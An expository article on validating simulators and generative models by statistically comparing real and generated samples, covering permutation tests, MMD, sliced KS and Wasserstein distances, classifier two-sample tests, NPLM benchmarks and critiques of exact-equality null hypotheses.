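# Validating Simulators and Generative Models by Comparing Real and Generated Data

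## What it means to compare real data with a model's data

A simulator is a computer program that produces artificial data from an explicit description of a mechanism, such as customers queueing at a bank, cars on a motorway or particles crossing a detector. A generative model also produces artificial data, but it is fitted to examples, such as images, protein structures or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind without an explicit description of the mechanism. Engineers use simulators to try out decisions that would be expensive or impossible to try on the real system, and physicists increasingly use generative models as fast substitutes for slow simulators. Both uses require checking whether the artificial data resemble real data closely enough to rely on. The usual method is to compare a sample from the model statistically with a sample of real data.

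A more direct check would need no generated sample. If a model came with a formula for the probability of any given observation (its likelihood), an analyst could use it to calculate how probable the model makes the real observations. Many models have no usable formula. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain why with a program that simulates throwing a ball. The user sets an angle, and the program adds a random tailwind and some measurement error to produce a distance. The program is easy to run, but calculating the exact probability of a 13-metre throw requires a sum over every possible tailwind. That sum is manageable for one ball, but a realistic simulator may contain thousands of such hidden random quantities. Epidemic models and models of invading cells, both mentioned in *GenSBI* (2026), are also easy to run, but nobody can write down their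 likelihoods.

Some generative models also lack a likelihood that can be computed, such as generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce samples that a classifier can't distinguish from real data (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*). Other families do have a likelihood, but comparing samples is still useful for them because it exposes different kinds of failure than the likelihood does (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026, *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*).

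### Verification, validation and model calibration

Verification checks whether a program does what its designers intended, and validation checks whether its output matches the world well enough. A program can pass verification and fail validation. *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016) describes a simulation of a computer system that produced graphs different from the real machine's. The program correctly implemented the description that the modellers had worked from, but the graphs differed because that description gave the wrong rule for scheduling jobs.

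Verification also takes much less work than validation because it needs no measurements of the real system. According to *CES* (2026), a paper on simulating networks of cloud and edge computers, most widely used simulators in that field have only been verified or tested by comparing one policy with another inside the simulation. Few researchers have checked such simulators against physical hardware.

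Definitions of validation agree that it is relative to a purpose, but they differ on whether the result is pass/fail or a matter of degree. Sargent and colleagues require a "satisfactory range of accuracy" for the intended application, which a model either has or lacks. The US Department of Defense, in an instruction on modelling (DoD 2024), defines validation as determining the *degree* to which a model accurately represents the real world "for the intended use".

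Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters until its output matches real data. Traffic engineers do this often, because no simulation of individual vehicles can include everything that affects a road. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2004 *Guidelines for Applying Traffic Microsimulation Modeling Software* gives the example of an analyst who sets the car-following sensitivity on one stretch of freeway to 95 because that value reproduces the observed average speed. The guidelines put error checking before calibration. If the analyst has coded the road network wrongly, calibration will find parameter values that compensate for the mistake, and the output will match the data on that stretch even though the network is still wrong.

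### The two-sample test

The standard statistical tool for the comparison is the two-sample test, which uses two samples to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution. This hypothesis is called the point null, and hardly anyone believes it, because it requires the real and generated distributions to be exactly equal. *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* (Law, 2022) calls it clearly false for any simulation, since a model is only an approximation. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (Badaracco, Benevedes et al., 2026) makes the same point about fitted models, because no finite set of training examples determines a distribution exactly. The point null is still a convenient starting place because it implies precisely how the two samples should behave.

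A test begins with a statistic, a number that grows as the samples look less alike. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a significance level chosen in advance, often 5%.

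A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error is failing to reject one that is false. In the simulation literature, where the null hypothesis is that the model is valid, Sargent and colleagues call the probability of a type I error (rejecting a valid model) the model builder's risk and the probability of a type II error (accepting an invalid one) the model user's risk. They consider it especially important to keep the user's risk small, but the significance level limits only the builder's risk.

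Power is the probability that a test rejects when the distributions do differ, so it is one minus the probability of a type II error. It depends on how the distributions differ and on the sample size, so calling a test "powerful" means little unless both are specified. The same test may reject almost always when simulated queues are twice as long as real ones and hardly ever when they are 2% longer, and larger samples raise its power in both cases. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) names power analysis as a way to decide how much data is enough.

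### A permutation test by hand

Suppose the real values are 1, 2 and 3, the generated values are 4, 5 and 6, and the statistic is the absolute difference between the two means. The means are 2 and 5, so the statistic is 3. Whether 3 is large depends on what values the statistic would take if the model were perfect.

If both samples came from the same distribution, any three of the six numbers would have been equally likely to be labeled "real". The test consists of computing the statistic for each of the 20 ways to choose three numbers from the six.

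| Absolute difference in means | Number of splits | One such "real" group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2.33 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1.67 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 0.33 | 6 | 1, 3, 6 |

Only two splits reach 3, the observed one and its reverse, which has 4, 5 and 6 as the "real" group. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so the test does not reject at the 5% level.

The p-value is oddly high for samples that do not overlap, and moving them further apart would not lower it. If the generated values were 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000, the same two splits would be the most extreme and the p-value would still be 0.10. With three values in each sample, this statistic cannot give a smaller p-value, so a test at the 5% level has no power to detect any difference. With four values in each sample there are 70 splits, and complete separation gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. The test can then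 reject at the 5% level, but only when the samples do not overlap.

With 100 values on each side, the number of possible splits has 59 digits, so the analyst shuffles the labels at random B times instead of listing every split. If k of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B). The added ones count the observed labelling as one of the possibilities, so the p-value is never zero. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

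The argument holds only if the values are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and simulation output often violates that condition. In Law's example, the data are the times that successive parts spend in a factory. When the factory is busy, all the parts in it take long, so neighbouring values rise and fall together. Shuffling the values one by one destroys this pattern, which a perfect model would also have. The usual remedy, which Sargent and colleagues describe for tests on means, is to run the simulation many times and treat each run's average as one observation, or to average over long batches within a run.

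### The statistic and the procedure that gives the p-value

Diefenbacher and colleagues separate the choice of a test statistic from the procedure that turns its value into a p-value, which they call its calibration. (Test calibration is unrelated to tuning a model's parameters.) In the example above, the statistic was the difference in means and the procedure was shuffling the labels. An analyst could change either one and keep the other, for example by comparing the difference in means with a theoretical curve, or by shuffling the labels and computing a different statistic.

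The statistic determines which differences a test can detect. Suppose the real values are 4, 5 and 6 and the generated values are 0, 5 and 10. Both means are 5, so a test that compares means has a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1, even though the generated values are more spread out. Also comparing the variances would detect this difference but miss others. For example, Bischoff and colleagues show three two-dimensional distributions that have the same mean and the same variance in each coordinate but quite different shapes.

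The procedure determines whether the stated error rate is true. Shuffling is popular because it works with any statistic, including one computed by a neural network. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) builds its statistics from trained networks and calibrates them by shuffling, which keeps the test valid even when the networks have learned badly, although the test then has less power. A statistic without such a procedure is hard to interpret. The chi-squared statistic for two histograms, for instance, depends on the bin width and the sample sizes, so Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend it mainly for ranking models against the same reference data at fixed sample sizes.

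### Why the real data must be held out

The real sample should be held-out data, meaning data not used to fit or tune the model. A generative model that stored its training images and returned them at random would match those images almost perfectly, even though it had learned nothing about any others.

Some generative models mostly copy their training data. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, on subsets of a standard collection of small photographs. They then drew 500 images from each model. With 100 training photographs, 483 of the 500 images were near-copies of a photograph in the training set. With 500 training photographs, 103 were near-copies, and with 50,000, none were.

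To detect copying, Majhi and Bagchi use held-out images in a permutation test of a different kind. They leave the generated images alone, pool the training images with an equal number of held-out ones, and shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out". A model that has merely learned what such photographs look like should produce images no closer to the one group than to the other. The procedure turned out to matter as much as the statistic. An existing statistic for data copying, read against a normal curve, flagged 10 of 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. Calibrated by shuffling, the same statistic flagged five. The change of procedure had also changed the null hypothesis: a model that concentrates on typical images lies close to *every* real image, which the older test counts as copying and the shuffling does not. (Nor were the remaining five copying. Their output did depend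 on the particular training images, which is enough to make the null false.)

Held-out data serve this purpose only if they come from the same source as the training data, ideally through a random split of one pool. Majhi and Bagchi had no random split for Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, so they had to assume that the held-out images matched the training images.

A simulator can appear valid because its parameters were tuned to the same data used to test it. An analyst who sets the car-following sensitivity to reproduce Tuesday's speeds learns little when the model then reproduces them. The 2004 FHWA text therefore defines validation as a check against field data that the analyst did not use in calibration. The glossary of the later edition, *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2019), omits this condition from its definition. The Department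 of Defense manual is stricter and forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it.

### When the "real" data come from a simulation

In particle physics, the reference sample often comes from another program. Researchers train a fast generative model on the output of a slow, trusted detector simulation, then compare the model's output with further output from that simulation. The advantage is that new held-out data require only computing time and come from exactly the distribution the model was meant to learn.

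But agreement shows only that the fast model reproduces the slow one. Badaracco and colleagues distinguish the fitted model's error relative to its training data from the simulation's error relative to nature, and a comparison with more simulated data can reveal only the first. Law warns that two models may agree because they share a mistake. In one of his cases, a US defence supply centre had an old ordering model whose total for 1996 came within 3% of the actual orders. The centre then judged a new model by comparing it with the old one, and their totals for 1998 differed by less than 6%. This comparison linked the new model to real orders only through the old model. Where nobody can observe the system, such a comparison may be the best available, but Sargent and colleagues caution that it usually cannot give a high degree of confidence.

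### Five views of what the comparison should deliver

The strictest view is that a valid model produces data that no good test can distinguish from real data. The test might use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from average similarities within and between the samples, or it might be a classifier two-sample test (C2ST), which trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Others hold that a model need only be close enough, and prefer an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, so rejecting it supports the model. People who rank many models often want only a distance that measures how far each one is from the data, without a verdict on whether it is valid. Simulation practitioners such as Law and Sargent hold that a model is valid only for a stated use, so it may be good enough for one decision and useless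 for another. A final view, closest to that of Diefenbacher and colleagues, is that the most useful result of a comparison is a map of where the model goes wrong.

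## The view that a valid model is one whose data no good test can tell from real data

If a model's data have exactly the same distribution as the real data, the two match on every quantity computed from them. For a bank queue, that includes the average wait, the share of customers who wait more than ten minutes and the way a busy noon carries over into one o'clock. The analyst does not have to decide in advance which quantities matter. This helps because people often reuse a model for purposes its builder never considered. However, the match is guaranteed only under the conditions that produced the data. Two models can match today's queue exactly and still predict different effects from hiring another cashier.

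No finite sample can prove that two distributions are equal, so people who hold this view judge a model by whether they can find differences between its data and real data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) proposes this standard for generative models whose likelihoods can't be computed, counting their samples as good if they are indistinguishable from the real data. A correctly calibrated test rarely rejects a perfect model, however complicated the statistic, so a rejection is hard to dismiss as bad luck. Anyone who suspects a flaw that existing tests would miss can build a new test for it. *Validation of Trace-Driven Simulation Models* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Van Groenendaal, 1996) also argues that statistical techniques yield reproducible, quantitative evidence about a model's quality.

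All this assumes that the tests are good. A good test has the false-alarm rate its user believes it has, and enough power to detect the errors the model is likely to contain. Even very simple tests can have the wrong false-alarm rate.

### Tests on a simulator's output

The traditional method is a t-test that compares a simulated output with the same output from the real system. Aimsun's *Statistical Methods for Model Validation*, part of a traffic simulator's manual, describes one for road detectors. The analyst subtracts the measured flow from the simulated flow in each five-minute interval, averages the differences and divides the average by its standard error. The analyst accepts the model if the result is not significant at any detector, or at any in a chosen subset.

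The procedure's false-alarm rate is higher than it appears. With 20 independent detectors, each tested at the 5% level, a perfect model would fail at one or more of them 64% of the time. Successive five-minute flows may also depend on one another, like the times in Law's factory example, and Aimsun suggests the same remedy, averages from independent runs.

Kleijnen's test addresses a different problem, that real and simulated outputs vary with their inputs. A week with slow deliveries costs a shop more than a week with fast ones, so comparing a slow real week with a fast simulated week is pointless. In a trace-driven simulation, the analyst feeds the recorded inputs into the model in their historical order. The analyst can then pair each real output X (say, one year's inventory cost) with a simulated output Y produced under the same demand.

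Kleijnen and colleagues prove that it is a mistake to use such pairs in the intuitive way, by fitting a straight line to Y against X and testing whether it has intercept 0 and slope 1. The slope of the regression line is ρσ_Y/σ_X, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y and the σs are their standard deviations. If the model is valid in the sense that X and Y have the same mean μ and the same variance, the slope is ρ and the intercept is μ(1 − ρ). Suppose that real and simulated costs both average 100, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The true line then has slope 0.8 and intercept 20, although the model is valid. A valid model gives slope 1 and intercept 0 only if the correlation is exactly 1, and no simulation achieves that unless it reproduces every random event in the real system. This is the "regression to mediocrity" that Francis Galton found in the heights of parents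 and children.

Their replacement uses the differences D = X − Y and the sums S = X + Y. The covariance of D and S equals the variance of X minus the variance of Y, so if the variances are equal, a regression of D on S has slope 0. If the means are equal too, the intercept is also 0. A joint F-test that the slope and intercept are both 0, available in any regression software, therefore tests whether the real and simulated outputs have the same mean and variance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and normally distributed.

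Kleijnen and colleagues checked both tests on an artificial inventory system, because with a real system they could not have known whether a rejection was correct. Daily demand had a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 50, and deliveries took five days on average. The simulated analysts had ten years of cost data and the exact demand history but not the delivery times, so they drew those at random. In 500 repetitions at the 10% level, the new test rejected a correct model about as often as it should, while the naive test rejected it substantially more often. When the analysts assumed wrong average delivery times, ranging from three to seven days, the new test rejected the model more often as the error grew.

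Researchers had been slow to drop the naive test. The economist Dennis Aigner had pointed out the mistake in 1972, but later articles repeated it, including one by Kleijnen himself in 1995. The Aimsun manual refers readers to that article and still offers the test of intercept 0 and slope 1 as a stricter option. According to Kleijnen and colleagues, however, Mayer, Stuart and Swain argued in 1994 that the naive test is valid for models with autocorrelated outputs.

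### Comparing all variables at once

The corrected test still compares only the mean and variance of one output. A model of people's heights and weights could get both histograms right but pair the heights with the weights at random. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that discrepancies may lie in correlations that can't be seen in any single variable, or in a small region of a space with many dimensions. To count as indistinguishable from real data, a model's data must also pass tests that compare all the variables together.

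One such test uses the energy distance, which needs only the distances between points. Let X and X′ be two independent real points and Y and Y′ two independent generated ones, and let E stand for an average:

energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Otherwise, the average distance between real and generated points exceeds the mean of the two within-sample averages, and the result is positive. In the earlier example, where a test on means failed to tell the samples apart, the real values were 4, 5 and 6 and the generated values were 0, 5 and 10. If each value makes up a third of a large sample, the average distance is 3.56 between the samples, 0.89 within the real one and 4.44 within the generated one, so the energy distance is 7.11 − 0.89 − 4.44 = 1.78.

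The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same structure but uses similarities. A function k, called a kernel, assigns each pair of points a similarity, and

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

This formula becomes the energy distance when the kernel is minus the distance between two points. A more common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The analyst must choose the bandwidth σ, which sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. If σ is very large, the statistic detects little except a difference in means. If σ is very small, almost no two points count as similar and the statistic is mostly noise.

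To estimate MMD² from samples, the analyst replaces each E with an average over pairs of distinct points. Shuffling the labels then gives a p-value, as in the permutation test on means. With 50,000 points in each sample, there are about five billion pairs, so the calculation is slow.

The kernel also determines whether the test can detect every difference. With a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) uses a fourth-power polynomial kernel. This kernel needs no bandwidth, but even with unlimited data it cannot separate distributions that agree on all moments up to the fourth. Moments are averages of powers and products of the variables, such as means, variances and covariances.

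The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) write the MMD as the largest difference between the average of a function h over real points and its average over generated points, where h ranges over all functions that the kernel allows up to a fixed size. The maximizing h is called the witness function, and it is high where real data are more common and low where generated data are more common. Kübler and colleagues also point out that a test this flexible, which can detect any difference given enough data, often has less power at realistic sample sizes than one aimed at the difference that is actually present.

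### Sliced tests

Two samples are much easier to compare in one dimension, where the analyst can sort them. The Wasserstein distance pairs the smallest real value with the smallest generated value, the second smallest with the second smallest and so on, then averages the gaps. For the samples 4, 5, 6 and 0, 5, 10, the gaps are 4, 0 and 4, so the distance is 2.67. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it is the smallest average distance the points of one sample would have to move to turn it into the other. A cumulative curve shows the fraction of a sample at or below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two samples' cumulative curves, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sample sizes. In the example, the largest gap is one third.

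Slicing extends both statistics to many dimensions. The analyst projects every point onto a random direction, computes the one-dimensional statistic, and averages the results over many such directions. These projections reveal differences in correlation that comparing each variable separately would miss. Suppose that height and weight, each scaled to have a variance of 1, have the same individual distributions in the real and generated data, but their correlation is 0.5 in the real data and 0 in the generated data. Along the diagonal direction, which weights both variables equally, the real data have a variance of 1.5 and the generated data have a variance of 1.

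The sliced Wasserstein distance was already in use when Grossi and colleagues introduced the sliced KS statistic. They also tested a simpler statistic, the mean KS, which averages the KS statistic over only the original variables. It is fast to compute, but it cannot detect the random pairing of heights with weights.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Instead of choosing a distance, an analyst can train a classifier to find whatever difference there is. The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) of Lopez-Paz and Oquab has five steps:

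1. Label the real points 0 and an equal number of generated points 1.
2. Shuffle the combined data and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test set.
5. Reject the hypothesis of equal distributions if the accuracy is too far above one half to be chance.

If the distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the number of correct answers in n test cases follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. Accuracy then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)). For 1,000 test cases the standard deviation is 0.016, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when accuracy exceeds about 0.526.

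Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.55, a test set of 1,000 gives a power of about 94%. At a true accuracy of 0.52, power falls to about 35%. Power depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the number of test cases, so the analyst has to divide the data between training and testing. In their experiments, a network with only 20 hidden units distinguished machine-learning papers on different topics in every trial, with 138 to 394 test cases. When both samples came from the same topic, it gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

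Accuracy has a further advantage over most statistics, which is that it sets a minimum on how different the distributions are. The total variation distance between the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Let A be the set of points that the classifier labels "real". When half the cases are real, its accuracy is

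a = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A))

so P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1. Since A is one possible event, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1. (*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same bound by way of the best possible classifier.) An accuracy of 0.6 means that some event differs in probability by at least 20 percentage points.

That calculation uses the classifier's true accuracy, but the analyst has only an estimate. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) allows for the error in that estimate by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the bound. If a classifier correctly labels 60% of 500 real cases and 60% of 500 generated ones, the standard error of the bound is 0.031, and the total variation distance is at least about 0.15 with 95% confidence. An accuracy of 0.526, the threshold of the test,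 gives a corrected bound of about zero.

The bound works in only one direction, because a low accuracy may mean either that the distributions are close or that the classifier is poor. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that 2a − 1 falls short of the true distance by twice the difference between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. For a real data set, that difference is unknown.

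A well-trained classifier can fail to reveal a difference if the test statistic is accuracy. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional normal distribution and 10,000 from a mixture that was 99% the same distribution and 1% a copy shifted in two coordinates. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on separate data. Under the standard rule, which assigns a point to the mixture if the estimated probability that it came from there exceeds 0.5, the forest did no better than chance and the p-value was 0.65. When they raised the cutoff to 0.7, the forest assigned only 88 points to the mixture, but 75 of them came from it, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. The forest had learned the difference, but at the 0.5 cutoff, thousands of guesses about ordinary points hid the few informative ones.

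Trying several cutoffs and reporting the best one inflates the false-alarm rate, so Michel and Näf provide a bound that accounts for the search. Kübler and colleagues avoid cutoffs altogether. Their statistic is the average classifier score of the real test points minus that of the generated ones, so more confident predictions count for more. They prove that the function that minimises squared prediction error also maximises the test's asymptotic power, so standard machine-learning software can train it. Shuffling the scores gives the p-value without retraining the classifier.

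### The likelihood ratio and the New Physics Learning Machine

There is a theoretical limit to how good a test can be. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Getting 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 7.5 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. This number is the likelihood ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) states that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false-alarm rate has higher power than one that rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is large enough.

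In validation, an analyst never fully knows the alternative, because someone who knew exactly how the model was wrong would not need a test. But in experiments with artificial errors, researchers know both distributions, so they can use the likelihood ratio to measure how far a practical test falls short of the best possible one.

A classifier can also estimate the ratio from data. With equal sample sizes, the best possible classifier gives a point x the score s(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the reference data and the data under test, so s/(1 − s) equals q/p. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) uses this fact. Particle physicists developed it to search collider data for departures from known physics, and *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) applies NPLM to generators.

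The version they use trains a function f(x), a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on data points, to separate a reference sample from a sample under test. A penalty on large weights keeps f from becoming too complicated. With enough data, f approaches log(q/p): it is zero where the densities agree, positive where the tested sample has too many points and negative where it has too few. For n reference points x and m tested points y, the statistic is

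t = 2 [ Σ f(y) − (m/n) Σ (e^f(x) − 1) ]

If f is exactly log(q/p), the second sum is zero on average and t is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The second sum is needed because the learned f is never exact. Without that sum, a function that was large everywhere would produce a large t even if it captured no difference between p and q.

A C2ST sets aside some data for testing, but NPLM computes t on the same points that trained f. This avoids splitting the sample, but f partly fits the noise, so t is well above zero even when the distributions are equal. To find out how large t gets by chance, the analyst draws many new samples from the reference distribution and repeats the whole procedure, including training, on each. Estimating very small p-values this way would take a huge number of repetitions, so Cappelli and colleagues fit a chi-squared curve to the values of t they have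 and read the p-value from its tail. Their most extreme p-values therefore depend on the curve, which fitted well in every case they checked, though they do not yet know why.

They tried the method on normalizing flows, a type of generative model that transforms simple random noise into data through reversible steps. The real data came from mixtures of three Gaussian distributions in 4 to 30 dimensions. They reported the results as Z-scores, which express a p-value as a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In four dimensions, with 10,000 generated points, the median Z-score fell as the training set grew, as one would expect, from 9.9 for a flow trained on 100,000 examples to 4.8 for 200,000 and 1.9 for 500,000.

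Whether the best flow was "indistinguishable" from real data depended on the sample size and on which distribution served as the reference. With real data as the reference, the flow's median Z-score was 0.4 with 5,000 generated points and 5.9 with 40,000. When Cappelli and colleagues made the flow the reference and tested real data against it, the score at 40,000 points fell to 4.1. They attribute the drop to the flow placing some probability where real data are absent. Generated points in those regions stand out against the real distribution, but real points rarely fall where an overly broad model assigns low probability.

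### How the tests perform against known errors

In 2024, Grossi and colleagues devised a way to compare the many available tests. They distort a reference distribution by an amount set by a parameter ε. For each test, they find the ε at which the statistic, averaged over 100 repetitions, reaches the threshold for rejection at the 5% level, so the test detects a distortion of that size only about half the time. A smaller ε means a more sensitive test.

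They used seven kinds of damage, which shift the means, widen the spread, weaken the correlations, raise every value to a power slightly above or below one, or add one of two types of random noise. The reference distributions were single Gaussians with correlated variables and mixtures of Gaussians, in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, with 10,000 to 100,000 points per sample. They also used JetNet, a set of 177,252 simulated jets (sprays of particles), each described by either 3 features of the whole jet or 90 features of its individual particles.

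The tests were the sliced Wasserstein distance, the mean and sliced KS statistics, the MMD with the polynomial kernel and a Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances. A follow-up paper, *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025), added NPLM. The table gives its results for a mixture of Gaussians in 20 dimensions with 50,000 points per sample.

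| Test | Smallest detectable shift in means (ε) | Smallest detectable loss of correlation (ε) | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KS | 0.0048 | none | 0.016 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.058 | 0.0055 | 0.28 |
| MMD (polynomial kernel) | 0.044 | 0.017 | 1.4 |
| NPLM | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 6.2 |
| Exact likelihood ratio | 0.00021 | not computable | – |

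For correlations, ε is the fraction of values in each variable that the researchers shuffled independently of the other variables. NPLM detected the change when they shuffled 0.15% of the values, or 75 out of 50,000. The mean KS statistic could not detect it even when they shuffled all the values, as its construction implies. For shifts in the mean, the mean KS statistic was second only to NPLM among the practical tests and ran about 400 times faster than NPLM. Even NPLM needed a shift 12 times as large as the exact likelihood ratio did, which shows how much sensitivity an analyst loses by not knowing the form of the error in advance.

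The ranking changed with the data. On a single correlated Gaussian in 20 dimensions, the mean KS statistic lost its advantage, and all the tests in the 2024 comparison except the likelihood ratio detected shifts of about 0.05 to 0.06. Grossi and colleagues suggest that the mean KS statistic does well on mixtures because a small change in the separate peaks of a distribution has a large effect on the cumulative curve. The Fréchet distance was the most sensitive of these tests to lost correlations throughout, as expected of a statistic built from covariances. The MMD did less well, but this may not be true of the method in general, since they tried only the polynomial kernel and left Gaussian kernels to future work.

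The features' units also affected the results. In the raw jet data, one feature is a momentum with large numerical values, which dominates any statistic based on distances. After Grossi and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance, the smallest loss of correlation that the Fréchet distance could detect fell from 0.22 to 0.006. The mean KS results hardly changed, because rescaling a feature does not alter the gap between two cumulative curves.

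Grossi and colleagues (2025) conclude that NPLM is the most robust test and was the best or second best in every scenario they tested. Their results support this for the 3 jet features, where NPLM could detect shifts in the mean hundreds of times smaller than any other test could, but not for the 90 particle features. With 90 features and 20,000 jets per sample, NPLM was the most sensitive test for only two of the seven kinds of damage. It came third for three others, and for powers slightly below one it came last, needing more than three times as much damage as the mean KS statistic did. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that NPLM's advantage shrinks in high dimensions, a difficulty that affects many tests.

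NPLM is also slow. To calibrate it for the 20-dimensional mixture, the researchers ran 10,000 tests on pairs of reference samples, which took about 17 hours, compared with under three minutes for the mean KS statistic. They first had to choose the width of the Gaussian bumps, their number and the strength of the penalty, and these choices affect which errors the test detects best. Grossi and colleagues therefore recommend fast tests while a generator is being developed and NPLM for the final check. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional normalizing Flows* (Cosso, 2026) uses the 2024 framework to evaluate a model that adds fine detail to coarse readings from a particle detector.

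No practical test in these experiments was best against every error, so "no good test can tell" has to refer to a set of tests. An analyst could, for example, combine the mean KS statistic with the Fréchet distance, which detects the lost correlations that the KS statistic misses. Running both takes about 0.3 seconds on the 20-dimensional mixture. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the analyst can run each test at the 2.5% level, which slightly reduces the power of each.

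## The view that a model need only be close enough

Larger samples and better sets of tests make it easier to find a difference between real and generated data. Critics of the strict standard argue that some difference is certain to exist, and that the analyst needs to know whether it is small enough to ignore.

### Why exact equality is never true

Law argues that the point null is false for every simulation. If so, an analyst knows this before collecting any data and learns little from a rejection except that the sample was large enough to detect the difference.

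The point predates computer simulation. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes a 1938 article by Berkson, who predicted that a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 physical measurements of any kind would fail a chi-squared test. Berkson argued that if everyone knows the result for a large sample in advance, there is no use running the test on a smaller one.

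A test can reject a model because of a trivial difference. Lindsay and Liu tested whether the heights of 2,603 women, recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, followed a normal curve. The KS test gave a p-value above 0.10. When they rounded the heights to whole centimetres, which moves no height by more than half a centimetre, the p-value fell to 0.000.

To see how the sample size drives the result, suppose that simulated waiting times are on average 0.02 standard deviations longer than real ones. If the standard deviation is five minutes, the difference is six seconds. With n cases in each sample, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. If the samples show a difference of exactly 0.02, then

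z = 0.02 / √(2/n)

and the usual test rejects at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 1,000 cases per sample, z is about 0.45. It reaches 2.0 with 20,000 cases and 14 with a million. The model is equally good in all three comparisons.

Lindsay and Liu turn this dependence into a measure of quality called the model credibility index, which is the sample size at which a given test would reject the model half the time. For the waiting times it is about 19,200 cases per sample, and it would be a quarter of that if the difference were twice as large. Their real example uses the blood pressures of 1,239 women, which look normal except in the tails but fail the KS test with a p-value of 0.0016. They drew smaller samples from these values and found that the test rejects half the time at a sample size of 315 and only 13% of the time at 100. The index does not depend on how much data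 the analyst collected, but it does depend on the test. The chi-squared test gave 240 and the Shapiro–Wilk normality test gave 220.

### What significance tests are still good for

*Significance testing without truth* (2013) argues that the purpose of a significance test is to gauge whether a discrepancy is larger than random fluctuations would produce, and that it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the model could be exactly right. *An introduction to how chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport* (2012) makes the same argument for models known to be inexact. With 1,000 waiting times per sample, the z of 0.45 means that the difference may be due to chance, and that adjusting the model to remove it may only fit noise. This is a good reason to run the test, but not a reason to treat every significant difference as important.

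Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, examine a version of the argument that is common in simulation. Significance grows with sample size and simulated cases take almost no effort to generate, so anyone can make a minuscule effect significant. They accept the mathematics but attribute the problem to treating simulated cases as if they were observations.

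The paper illustrates this with two samples of 50 values from the same normal distribution and a normal model fitted to each. When 50 values were generated from each model, a rank test found no difference between them. When 500 were generated from each, the test found a difference. (The paper swaps "reject" and "confirm" when describing these results.) The two models differed slightly because each had been fitted to a different small sample, but the extra generated values contained no new information about the original distribution.

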